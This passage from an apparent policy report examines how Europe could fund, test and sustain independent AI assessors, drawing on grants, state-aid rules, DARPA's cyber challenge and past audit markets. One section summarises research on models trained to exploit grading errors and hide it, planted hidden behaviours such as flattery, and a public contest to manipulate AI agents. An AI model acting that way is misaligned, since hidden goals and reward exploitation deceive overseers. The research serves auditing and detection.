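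The calls close on 18 March 2027. The Commission then has up to five months to inform applicants and another three to sign agreements, so money might not arrive until November 2027. A grant on this timetable can pay for a doctoral project or a new method of studying a model's internals, but it can't help an assessor that needs three more biologists before the next major model release.

### National programmes

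France's publicly funded Confiance.ai programme worked on the reliability of AI from 2021 to 2024, with a budget of about €45 million. It brought together research institutes and companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales. They developed a method for building and checking AI in critical systems, and a catalogue of software tools. Most participants wanted to make their own products reliable, so the programme did more for testing inside companies than for independent assessors.

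LNE is a better example of support for an assessor. It coordinates the French partners in three TEFs, according to LNE, and offers subsidised testing to small private companies with a prototype. LNE was already an established testing laboratory, so the grants could add AI expertise to its existing skills. France also leads ALT-EDIC, a joint European project on language technology. According to the OECD, the project includes evaluating advanced AI models. This is closer to an external evaluator's work than a robot field trial is.

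German public funding has helped produce assessment methods that anyone can use. In 2021, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published a free catalogue for assessing AI applications, with support from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It covers six aspects of trustworthiness, including reliability and data protection. A new assurance firm can start from such a catalogue instead of writing its own.

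Germany has also piloted a regulatory sandbox. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* reports that the pilot, which ended with a final report in March 2026, worked through two examples of medical AI and produced a document on the requirements for such devices. Manufacturers and notified bodies can both prepare from this document. But the sandbox is for particular AI systems, and neither German example adds to the number of people who can evaluate a frontier model.

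### How much may a member state pay?

EU law restricts state aid, meaning public money that gives some businesses an advantage over others. Grants that the Commission manages itself don't count as state aid, but a member state's contribution to the same project can. A government that wants to give state aid to an assessor normally needs the Commission's approval, unless the aid fits a standard exemption.

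A government's payment for an evaluation isn't aid if it holds an open tender and pays a market price, because the assessor gets no special advantage. Funding for independent university research isn't aid either, as long as the university publishes the results and keeps separate accounts for its commercial work. A university group could therefore develop a public test of loss-of-control risk with full state funding, while a company selling the same test would usually have to pay part of the cost.

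The main exemptions leave considerable room for a small company:

| Type of aid | What it can pay for | Usual limit for a small company |
|---|---|---|
| Minor aid ("de minimis") | Almost anything | €300,000 over three years |
| Start-up aid | Starting a company that is under five years old | €500,000, or €1 million if the company counts as innovative |
| Research aid | A new assessment method | 70% of the cost of industrial research, or 45% for development closer to the market |
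| Aid for test facilities | Buildings and equipment that several users can book | 45% of the investment |
| Innovation support | Advice and testing that the company buys | 100%, up to €220,000 over three years |

Except for the limit on minor aid, these limits come from the EU's General Block Exemption Regulation. Its current version runs to the end of 2026, so governments planning later programmes will have to check the new figures. Some limits are higher in certain cases, for example in poorer regions or if a company shares its research results widely. Large companies get lower percentages. A government can also ask the Commission to approve a bigger programme, but that takes time.

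Start-up aid for an innovative company could cover the illustrative assessor's shortfall in the entry model, whether it waited one year for demand (€0.52 million) or three (€0.95 million). Minor aid would not cover either shortfall. State-aid rules are therefore not the reason Europe has so few external evaluators. A member state with €10 million to spend could legally offer ten new companies nearly €1 million each, although it probably wouldn't find ten with suitable staff.

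The last row of the table covers grants to assessors' customers. A government could pay the full cost of an independent test for a small software company, but OpenAI is far too large to qualify.

### Pay the assessor or its customer?

In September 2025, the UK government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to pay for new assessment methods, and it planned to open the first round in spring 2026. The fund could support 22 projects if the average award were £500,000. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the money will support research, pilots and prototypes, with a focus on highly capable AI systems. The entry, updated on 28 July 2026, lists the fund as active but mentions no awards, so the fund hasn't yet produced evidence that paying for new methods leads to better assessments or more assessors.

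In its Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025, Singapore's government-backed AI Verify Foundation paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI in their own products or services. Each pair had to decide what could go wrong in that application and how to test for it. The pilot thus gave testers a real system to work on and a client who wanted the results. New assessors find both hard to get, and a research grant doesn't provide them.

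The foundation's report, published in May 2025, is mostly about how to test. Standard benchmarks were of limited use because the important risks depended on the application. Hardly anyone had suitable test data, so the participants had to create realistic and deliberately difficult examples. Checking only the final answer could miss the cause of an error, so it helped to check intermediate steps too. AI models could grade other models' answers, but only if people checked the grading carefully.

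Such lessons are useful to any assurance firm, and a tester working alone would probably have learned them more slowly. But the pilot couldn't show that a subsidy creates lasting demand, because it had no comparison group and the organisations that joined were already interested in testing. A follow-up would have to count how many of them paid full price for another test a year later.

Whether a government should fund assessors or subsidise their customers depends on the market. For €500,000, it could give one grant to a new assessor or pay half the bill for 20 assessments that cost €50,000 each. The subsidy would create €1 million of sales if none of the customers would have bought an assessment without it. Customers could also choose their assessor, although some would choose the most lenient one. The government could limit this by accepting only assessors that meet a published standard.

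Paying the customers of general assurance firms makes more sense than paying the firms, which already outnumber their willing customers. This makes almost no sense for external evaluators, because a voucher for OpenAI would only replace OpenAI's money with the taxpayer's. Public money for external evaluators should therefore go to the evaluators, or to the facilities and methods they share.

### Do grants add anything?

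The best evidence on whether grants help small firms comes from the American Small Business Innovation Research programme, under which federal agencies fund research by small companies. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied the Department of Energy's part of the programme. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many of the top-ranked companies received grants. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should have been about equally good, so later differences between them were probably due to the grant.

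An early award of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from roughly 10% to 19%. It also increased patents and revenue, and the benefits were greater for companies short of money. A second award of about $1 million did far less to attract investors. Howell concluded that the early money worked because it paid for a prototype, which showed investors whether the technology was any good, and probably not because winning was prestigious.

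*The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) had much less encouraging results. It found that grants had no effect on employment, and that each dollar of grant replaced about a dollar that the company would have spent on research itself, which is complete crowding out. Better companies tend to win more grants, so simply comparing winners and losers exaggerates what grants achieve. Wallsten dealt with this by using differences in how much money agencies had for each company's kind of research, which affected the company's chance of winning but not its quality.

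The two findings can be reconciled because they involve different kinds of companies. Wallsten's evidence on research spending came from companies listed on the stock exchange, which had their own research budgets and could cut them when they received a grant. Many of Howell's companies were young and had no such budget to cut. If the same pattern applies to assessors, a grant to a large consultancy will mostly pay for work it had already planned, while a grant to five biologists with no investors may create a new firm. METR is between these two cases. It is small, but after its recent fundraising it could probably pay for a promising test itself.

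Crowding out can make a grant programme expensive even when some of the money goes to firms that need it to enter the market. Suppose a government gives ten assessors €600,000 each. If four would have entered anyway, the programme adds six assessors for €6 million, or €1 million each. If eight would have entered anyway, each additional assessor costs €3 million. The government can't tell which firms would have entered anyway, and all ten have a reason to say they need the money. Asking for evidence that investors and donors turned them down would help a little, but starting with small grants would help more because each mistake would cost less.

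### How assessors differ from product developers

The companies funded by the Department of Energy were developing products such as batteries and solar panels. Investors can imagine millions of buyers for a battery whose prototype works, but a prototype test for bioweapons risk may work perfectly and still interest only seven providers, all of which can decline to use it. The prototypes Howell studied removed doubts about the technology, but investors in a new evaluator worry at least as much about the law and about whether any provider will give it access.

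Success is also harder to recognise. Rising revenue is a fairly good sign for a battery company, because customers usually notice whether a battery works, but an assessor's revenue could rise because providers find the assessor easy to please. Patents are a poor measure too, since a good test may be more useful if everyone can copy it. A government that judged its grants by revenue or patents could reward the wrong assessors. It would do better to check whether a second team can reproduce the results and whether the test reveals problems that the provider missed.

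Howell's clearest result concerns venture capital, which matters less for AI assessors because several of the best are non-profits. The equivalent for a non-profit would be a long-term donor or a public contract, and nobody knows whether an early grant would double its chance of getting one.

The case for small early grants is still reasonable. A government could offer ten teams €150,000 each to build a prototype test within six months, on condition that a provider had agreed to let them try it on a real model. This would cost €1.5 million, the same as the pilot for the Article 84 testing bodies.

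## What can competitions do?

A competition can measure how good an assessor is, which a contract or grant doesn't do by itself. For example, a public body can hide defects in AI models, invite assessors to look for them, and check their reports against the list of hidden defects. Competitions are less good at building up assessors, because most entrants lose and the winner may have no customers afterwards. The American defence research agency DARPA ran the best-documented contest in a related field and combined the prizes with several other kinds of support.

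### When to offer a prize

A prize is usually better than a grant or a contract if the organiser can measure success, nobody knows the best method, and entrants can afford to lose. Several teams can then try different approaches, and the organiser doesn't have to guess which will work. If the method is well established, such as putting SecureBio's existing virology questions to a new model, the AI Office should pay a competent assessor to apply it.

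Teams that lose a competition still bear their costs, which limits how many will enter. If N equally good teams compete for a prize of V euros, each can expect to win V ÷ N on average, and entering makes financial sense only if that covers the cost. If each team had to spend €150,000, a €1 million prize would attract at most six. Together they would spend €900,000, so the government would save nothing compared with funding all six attempts. Its main gain would be paying nothing if every team failed. Five of the six teams would lose €150,000 each. A large consultancy can survive that loss, but for a small non-profit it is about one employee's salary and overheads for a year.

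Some parts of AI assessment are easy to score. An organiser can plant a defect and check whether an assessor finds it, or count successful attacks on a model's safeguards. The best methods are still uncertain. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that tools that help uncover hidden behaviour in some models can worsen the results in others.

Reviewing a company's risk management is much harder to score. When METR reviewed four AI companies in early 2026, nobody had an answer key to check its conclusions against. An organiser could plant contradictions in a fictional company's safety documents and count how many an assessor noticed, but this would mostly test careful reading. It wouldn't show whether the assessor was right to consider the remaining risk acceptable, because experts disagree about that. Contracts and grants are better for this work.

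### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA challenged teams to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants advanced from the semifinal and received $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024). At the final in August 2025, DARPA awarded another $8.5 million: $4 million to Team Atlanta, $3 million to the security firm Trail of Bits and $1.5 million to Theori.

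Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the finalists' code and the competition's records. In the final, the systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credits. A team earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed and up to six for repairing it. Last-minute submissions earned only half as many points.

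The rules also lightly penalised inaccurate submissions. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13% of its points on that task. The penalties still moved Theori from ahead of Trail of Bits to 8.7 points behind, so it won $1.5 million less.

According to MeriTalk, the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, repaired 43, and discovered 18 real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws.

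The ranking is a less reliable guide to technical skill. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to whether their systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that reliably applied standard techniques could have finished in the top three. Reliability matters to buyers of such a system, but organisers of a contest for assessors should record why an entrant failed, since a computer fault could make an excellent biologist score badly.

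Automated marking can also pass faulty work. Zhang and colleagues tested two general AI repair tools, and many of the tools' repairs passed every automated check. Experts then examined these repairs by hand and rejected 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's. A contest for assessors would need similar expert checks, which would add to its cost.

### What happened to the teams

DARPA helped the teams find users for their systems. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, finalists had to publish their code and could get help selling their technology. DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists whose systems helped protect critical infrastructure. CyberScoop reported that the three winners planned to spend most of their prize money on further research or explore ways to sell the technology.

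The code was difficult for others to use because the teams had built their systems for large rented computer clusters. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small software project needs something that runs cheaply on one machine. Georgia Tech, whose researchers were part of Team Atlanta, has since adapted the winning system to run on laptops. It did this within OSS-CRS, a shared framework that lets people combine different teams' systems.

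The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) now hosts OSS-CRS and another finalist's system. OpenSSF reports that Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. This is a good result for a public research programme, but a foundation had to take over some of the work after the prizes were awarded. Links with the companies that run critical infrastructure were still at an early stage when Cybersecurity Dive interviewed DARPA and several winners.

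The contest also did more to improve tools than to create organisations. Trail of Bits and Theori were established companies, and Team Atlanta brought together engineers from three universities and Samsung Research. A similar prize for AI assessment might produce a better way to find backdoors without adding to the number of assessors in Europe.

### British contests and European Grand Challenges

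The British government's Fairness Innovation Challenge was closer to a grant programme than a prize. In October 2023 it offered up to £400,000 for ways to reduce bias in AI, with up to £130,000 for each project. The government paid for the best proposals, so applicants didn't have to finance the work themselves in the hope of winning. Three of the four winners were the Open University, King's College London and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The fourth, the company Coefficient Systems, worked on software that screens CVs. The challenge therefore funded mostly established research organisations and did little to create new assurance firms.

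Britain's AI Security Institute has used smaller rewards. In November 2024 it offered bounties for new tests of dangerous capabilities. It also supported a 2025 contest by the security company Gray Swan, in which members of the public made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Such contests suit people who can take part in their spare time, because they lose little if they don't win. They are a cheap way to collect attacks and find talented testers, but bounty income is too unpredictable for an assessor to rely on to pay its staff.

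The EU's Grand Challenges have so far supported companies that build AI. In the Large AI Grand Challenge, four European companies shared €1 million and 8 million hours of supercomputer time in 2024 to develop their models. The later Frontier AI Grand Challenge also offered supercomputer time. The winner, a consortium called EUROPA, will develop an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages.

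In its July 2026 cybersecurity action plan, the European Commission announced another Grand Challenge for the last quarter of that year. It will focus on repairing software flaws, which the Commission considers more urgent than finding them because AI is speeding up discovery more than repair. The competition is meant to bring together AI companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, and to test promising systems in realistic conditions. This could help the winners find users earlier than DARPA's teams did.

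None of the three challenges pays for independent evaluation of AI models. The action plan covers that in a separate call for an EU evaluation capacity. The Commission could add a contest for assessors at modest cost, and research on hidden defects suggests how to design it.

### Looking for hidden defects

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game". They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that found the hidden objective could examine the model's internals and its training data. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers.

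The result shows that skilled people can find a problem that a model has learned to hide. It is less useful for comparing assessors, because the four teams examined only one model and had different access to it. The exercise also didn't measure how often the teams would have raised false alarms about a harmless model. Once the organisers reveal the answer, the same people can't repeat the exercise.

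Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It succeeded in about 36% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% when it also had the best additional tool.

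Averaged across the tools, the agent's success rate ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. An organiser that plants every defect in the same way could therefore reward an assessor whose method rarely works on defects planted in other ways.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left the other eight clean. GPT-6 Astra examined every model three times without seeing its internals, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. But it also reported many other problems. Of the reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these failures described real but small irregularities, while 15% of all checkable reports described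 something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model.

Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 attempts on clean models. A contest that counted only the defects found would have given it an almost perfect score and hidden this weakness. But when Astra did find the planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first, so it makes sense to limit how many problems an assessor may report and require the assessor to rank them.

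### A blind test of assessors

A public body could turn these experiments into a regular test:

1. It prepares twelve models, plants one serious defect in each of eight, and leaves four clean. Assessors don't know how many are clean or what kinds of defect to expect.
2. Every assessor gets the same access and ten working days. It may report up to three problems per model, in order of seriousness, with evidence that the organiser can reproduce.
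3. The organiser counts the defects found and the false alarms, and records what the assessor spent on staff and computing.

The organiser would have to check every unexpected report before calling it a false alarm. The original model may have faults that nobody planted, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn about their own models, and an assessor shouldn't lose points for finding one. The evidence must include code and settings as well as results. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, argue from a small case study that technical choices that the published figures don't show can determine an audit's conclusion.

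Suppose three fictional assessors take the test, and each false alarm costs the client €5,000 to investigate:

| Assessor | Defects found (of 8) | False alarms | Assessor's cost (€) | Cost including false alarms (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| B | 8 | 20 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The best choice depends on how much a missed defect costs the client. Below €20,000 per defect, C is the cheapest overall, even though it misses five. Between €20,000 and €40,000, A is the best choice. Above €40,000, B is the best choice because it misses nothing and the client can afford to check its false alarms. A shop testing its chatbot could therefore reasonably hire C, while the AI Office should prefer B for bioweapons risk.

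A single score would hide this, so the organiser should publish all three measures even if it needs a formula to award the prize. Buyers who can't judge an assessor's methods could then at least compare results. The AI Office could also consider the results when it scores evaluators' qualifications.

A blind test is especially useful for newcomers, who could build a track record without persuading OpenAI or Google to give them access to a model. It can also compare assessors that use very different processes, so it doesn't require agreement on the right method. The UK government decided that the market wasn't ready for certificates for assurance processes, partly because best practice is still emerging and a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

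### How far to trust the scores

With only eight defects, luck strongly affects an assessor's score. An assessor that finds 70% of such defects on average would find seven or eight about a quarter of the time, and four or fewer about a fifth of the time. Testing four times as many defects would halve the uncertainty. Even with 24 flawed models, Liu and Yang could only say that Astra's true success rate was probably between 80% and 99%. The organiser should therefore publish the uncertainty and combine results over several rounds before ranking assessors whose scores are close.

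Assessors will also train for the test. Liu and Yang wrote a simple program that knew which three kinds of flaw to look for. It found all 24 flaws, and every report it made passed their check. It would have won a competition easily, but might have been useless against a fourth kind of flaw. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, so its result doesn't show what it would find without that hint.

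Organisers can limit training for the test by using new defects in every round and keeping their types secret. DARPA's organisers wrote most of their software flaws by hand so that AI models couldn't have seen them in training. They also held three unscored practice rounds with separate tasks, so that teams could get used to the system without seeing the scored tasks. Some training for the test is welcome, because an assessor that learns to find twenty kinds of hidden behaviour has gained a useful skill.

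Planted defects may still be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues used narrow extra training to give each model its behaviour, which can leave clearer traces inside a model than a problem that develops gradually. The test would also have to use open models unless a provider agreed to supply a closed one. A high score would be evidence of skill, but wouldn't prove that an assessor can find a subtle fault in the next OpenAI model.

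Buyers can also read too much into a clean result. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) compared ways of finding simulated weaknesses in an AI system. Methods that chose later questions based on earlier answers did much better than those that fixed the sample in advance. But an unreliable system can still pass a particular audit, and the paper warns that people may mistake such a pass for proof of robustness.

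The test also does not measure independence. An assessor has a clear incentive to report a defect when there is a prize for finding one, but might be less eager when a paying client would prefer not to know. A provider could check this by occasionally secretly planting a defect in a model it gives an assessor as part of an ordinary job, but the providers that most want a lenient assessor are the least likely to do so.

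### Paying teams before they win

Small teams can take part if the organiser carries more of the risk. DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each to enter, and paid the seven finalists a year before the final. Free computing also helped. Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams, used AI to write more than 90% of its code and came fourth in the final.

A European contest could use staged payments on a smaller scale. Any team could qualify at little cost by examining practice models, such as those published by Sheshadri and colleagues. The ten best teams would each get €30,000 to prepare for a first blind round, and the five best in that round would each get €100,000 to prepare for a harder one. With a final prize of €200,000, payments would total €1 million, plus the cost of preparing the models and checking the reports. The five teams eliminated after the first round would each leave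 with €30,000 and a published result, instead of having to cover all their own costs.

The prize would pay for one employee for little more than a year, after which the winner would need customers. An external evaluator has perhaps seven potential customers. The AI Office could solve part of this problem by promising to buy €200,000 of evaluations a year from the best assessors for two years, which would let them hire people instead of returning to their previous jobs.

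EU procurement law limits such promises. A public buyer may negotiate directly with the winner of a design contest if the contest's rules provide for it, but such a contest selects a plan or design, not a list of defects. The AI Office could ask entrants to submit an evaluation plan as well. A safer option is an ordinary tender in which blind-test results count heavily towards the quality score. Specialists who are good at finding defects but bad at writing bids would then have a better chance against the consultancies.

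The rules could also reward teams for becoming organisations. The AI Office could pay the last part of the prize only when the winner has set up a legal entity and has suitable information security and at least three full-time staff. A university group that wants to publish its method and return to research would miss this payment, so the AI Office should offer a separate prize for methods that anyone may use.

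## What happens when assessors and demand arrive at different times?

If customers arrive first, they have to queue, and the government may have to extend its deadline, as happened with the EU's medical device rules. If assessors arrive first, they pay staff who have too little to do, and the government may drop the assessment requirement they hired for, as the US Defense Department did in 2026. A requirement can also produce hardly any customers, as in New York, or create an audit market in little more than a year, as the EU's Digital Services Act did. Anyone who funds AI assessors now has to allow for all of these outcomes.

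### A queue for medical devices

The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. The regulation set stricter requirements for devices and for the notified bodies that certify them, and every notified body had to apply for a new designation. About 80 notified bodies had certified devices in the early 2010s. By 2020, member states had designated only 18 under the new rules, according to *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' European association. The number reached 52 in 2025.

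Manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on the market as well as for new ones, and more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission paid for, tracks how far the notified bodies fell behind:

| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
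|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| June 2024 | 25,987 | 8,900 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others.

The difference between the two columns doesn't measure the length of the queue, because the applications include changes to existing certificates and some applications that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and one application can lead to several certificates. Still, the wait is long. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025) reports that 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system and product together, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months.

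More assessors could have shortened only part of the wait, because manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time. In a 16-month procedure, the notified body has the file for less than seven months, so working twice as fast would save about three and a half. Incomplete applications were also the most common reason for refusal. If AI providers submit equally incomplete applications, some of the money for extra assessors would be better spent on helping applicants prepare.

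The number of notified bodies is a poor measure of how much work they can do. At the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 members had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, while 33 had issued fewer than 300.

The 2023 extension gave a manufacturer extra time only if it applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and signed a contract by September 2024. The notified bodies therefore kept their customers, although many came at once. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two of these surveys.

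The shortage may already be easing. The number of certificates grew by 45% in 2025, after doubling in 2024, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026). Team-NB's members also reduced their own assessment staff by 8% and their outside contractors by 21% in 2025, the first such fall in over ten years. Team-NB doesn't give a reason, and the waiting times suggest that work is still plentiful. But a subsidy designed during the shortage of 2022 and paid out in 2025 would have reached an industry that was already cutting staff.

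### American assessors lose their mandate

The US Defense Department, now the Department of War, recruited assessors before it had customers for them. It introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to have outsiders check how well its contractors protect sensitive information. A contractor that handles unclassified information critical to national security must meet 110 cybersecurity requirements, according to the DoD Inspector General (2025). A firm must complete 12 steps before it may check whether contractors meet them.

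The first CMMC assessors waited a long time for demand. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that the Biden administration reviewed the scheme in early 2021, cut its five levels to three and let many more contractors assess themselves. The scheme then remained largely on hold until late 2025. Third-party assessments were due to become a widespread contract requirement on 10 November 2026, but the department suspended the requirement on 13 July.

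The pause in CMMC Phase 2 also withdrew existing demand. A memo of 3 September ordered contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from current contracts and open solicitations, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme. The pause was still in force in mid-November.

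Economists call the likely result stranded capacity, meaning staff, tools and facilities put in place for customers who come too late or not at all. When the department announced the suspension, the scheme had 110 authorised assessor firms and over 1,000 certified assessors, according to The Cyber AB's *Statement on the Department of War's Suspension of CMMC Phase II Requirements*. Nearly 2,000 contractors had a final certificate, about 18 per assessor firm. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, said it was "surprised and disappointed" and pointed to the "immense investment" companies had already made.

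People in the business disagree about how busy assessors were before the suspension. *CMMC Bottleneck*, by the consultancy ISI, estimates that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026 but had capacity for 1,496, a utilization rate of only 8%. But *CMMC is (Not) Cancelled* (Camejo, 2026) describes months-long backlogs and assessors who could charge what they liked. KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* reports that one assessor firm was taking bookings well into 2027. Another firm, Redspin, told ExecutiveGov that waits weren't long and that its next opening was around November.

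All of them sell CMMC services, so none of their figures is very reliable by itself. ISI's own explanation is that many contractors weren't ready for the real assessment, so assessors spent their time on advice and mock assessments. This reconciles some of the accounts, because a firm doing that work can be fully booked and still issue few certificates.

The supposed shortage of assessors became an argument for suspending the duty. The US Small Business Administration warned that about 100 approved assessors could not serve all the firms affected. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained* (2026) put the number of affected firms at more than 120,000. The comparison is misleading because the 100 assessors are themselves firms, which can draw on over 1,000 certified individual assessors. If ISI's estimate is right, they could complete almost 18,000 certifications a year, more than the peak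 of about 16,000 that KLC Consulting expected under the phased plan.

Cost was a better argument. The Small Business Administration estimated that each certification costs a small company $593,800 if it needs a third-party assessment and $388,600 if it may assess itself. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told Congress he had been quoted just under $200,000, including preparation and repairs.

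Some demand survived the suspension. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 21.9% of the contractors Redspin surveyed in summer 2026 had delayed certification or slowed down considerably. The other 78% were continuing or already had their certificate, though those already certified won't need another assessment soon. Only 23.3% of the prime contractors, which hire the smaller firms, were relaxing their own requirements. External AI evaluators could benefit from similar private pressure if large companies refused to build on a model that no outsider had evaluated.

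### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires hiring tools to have been checked for bias by an independent auditor within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify job candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and don't have to tell anyone if they decide they aren't.

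The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

An auditor that had hired staff for hundreds of clients would have lost money when few came, whether the others were exempt or breaking the law. Assessors face a similar risk under the Code of Practice, because providers first judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. The main difference is that the AI Office will learn from the Model Reports which providers used the exemptions, while New York's officials had no such record.

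### Sixteen months to an audit market

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023. Auditors had to finish the first round by late August 2024, 16 months later, and most of the reports became public that November.

The Big Four accounting firms did much of the auditing. EY audited Google and Meta, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. Smaller specialists won a few contracts, such as Holistic AI's audit of Wikipedia. No government had to subsidise this market, because the customers were rich, the Commission had published their names, and they risked fines of up to 6% of global turnover. The accounting firms could also move staff from other audits.

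Critics complained that the first reports were hard to compare and often explained the auditors' tests vaguely. The law requires platforms to take "reasonable" and "effective" measures against risks such as disinformation, but few agreed standards existed for what that means, so auditors and platforms largely had to work out their own. Some auditors also declined to give an opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, arguably those the public most wanted to know about.

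Soder and Oueslati use these audits as a precedent for AI assessments. The audits are a useful guide to how quickly a firm duty can attract suppliers, but a poor guide to the kind of supplier it would attract for AI. An accounting firm can check whether a provider followed its own safety procedure, but it can't quickly train its accountants as virologists, and a strict deadline might only encourage it to sell a shallower evaluation.

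### Early arrivals under the AI Act

Certification companies started preparing for the high-risk rules well before the Digital Omnibus postponed them. In 2023, Germany's TÜV companies set up a joint venture, TÜV AI.Lab, to develop ways of testing AI. Suppose a notified body had hired five AI specialists, at €150,000 a year each, to be ready for the original date. A year's delay costs it €750,000 if they have no other work, or €300,000 if they can spend 60% of their time on other clients. A large certifier can afford either sum, but a new firm with no other line of business may not survive the delay.

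The EU could have reduced this loss by giving more time only to providers with a signed assessment contract, as it did in its medical device extension. Certifiers would then have had orders to plan around. But the condition would have been unfair to providers that couldn't yet find a notified body designated for their type of AI.

Weak use of the Code is a bigger risk to external evaluators than a formal postponement. Suppose public money creates three evaluators with eight employees each. At €150,000 per employee, they would cost €3.6 million a year in total. At €200,000 per engagement, they would need 18 engagements a year to cover their costs, or 43% of the middle estimate of 42. In the low case of eight engagements, winning every one would cover less than half of their costs.

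Assessment capacity is hard to maintain without demand. AI developers would readily hire an evaluator's staff, so an evaluator that runs out of work for a year may have nobody left when customers appear. The money wouldn't be entirely wasted, because the staff might make their new employers' models safer, but the public would have paid to train a developer's employees. Tests also become outdated, and one built two years before its first customer arrives may be too easy for the models available by then.

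The AI Office could make this risk easier to judge by publishing each year how many external evaluations providers commissioned and how often they used each exemption. It wouldn't have to name the providers. If providers used exemptions more often than they commissioned evaluations, governments would know to improve enforcement before funding another evaluator.

### Paying as demand appears

A funder can limit its losses by releasing the money in stages. It might give a new evaluator €200,000 to build a test, another €200,000 when a provider agrees to give the evaluator access to a model, and a final €200,000 when the evaluator signs its first paid contract. If no provider agrees to give access, the funder loses €200,000 instead of €600,000.

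Forecasts of demand are unreliable, so the payments should depend on events that the funder can verify, such as a signed contract, which is much better evidence. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* (Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo et al., 2025), a market analysis for a European data and AI association, found no independent data on how fast the market for trustworthy AI is growing.

Staged payments, however, move the risk from the funder to the evaluator, which may not be able to hire a biologist when next year's funding is uncertain. If the stages are too strict, only firms that don't need the grant will apply.

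Each side should bear the risks it controls. An evaluator should lose money if it builds a bad test or can't persuade any client to use it. But the EU decides when the duties it imposes begin, so a grant agreement should include a monthly payment that starts if the EU postpones them. Covering half the salaries of a team of five would cost about €31,000 a month, or €375,000 for a year's delay. This would keep most of the team together and give the EU a small reason to stick to its dates.

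### Guaranteed minimum orders

A public buyer can also guarantee an evaluator a minimum amount of work. The US Defense Department did not do this. Its agreement with The Cyber AB is a "non-cost contract", and assessor firms had to find their own customers. Suspending the requirement therefore cost the department little, but the assessors lost expected sales.

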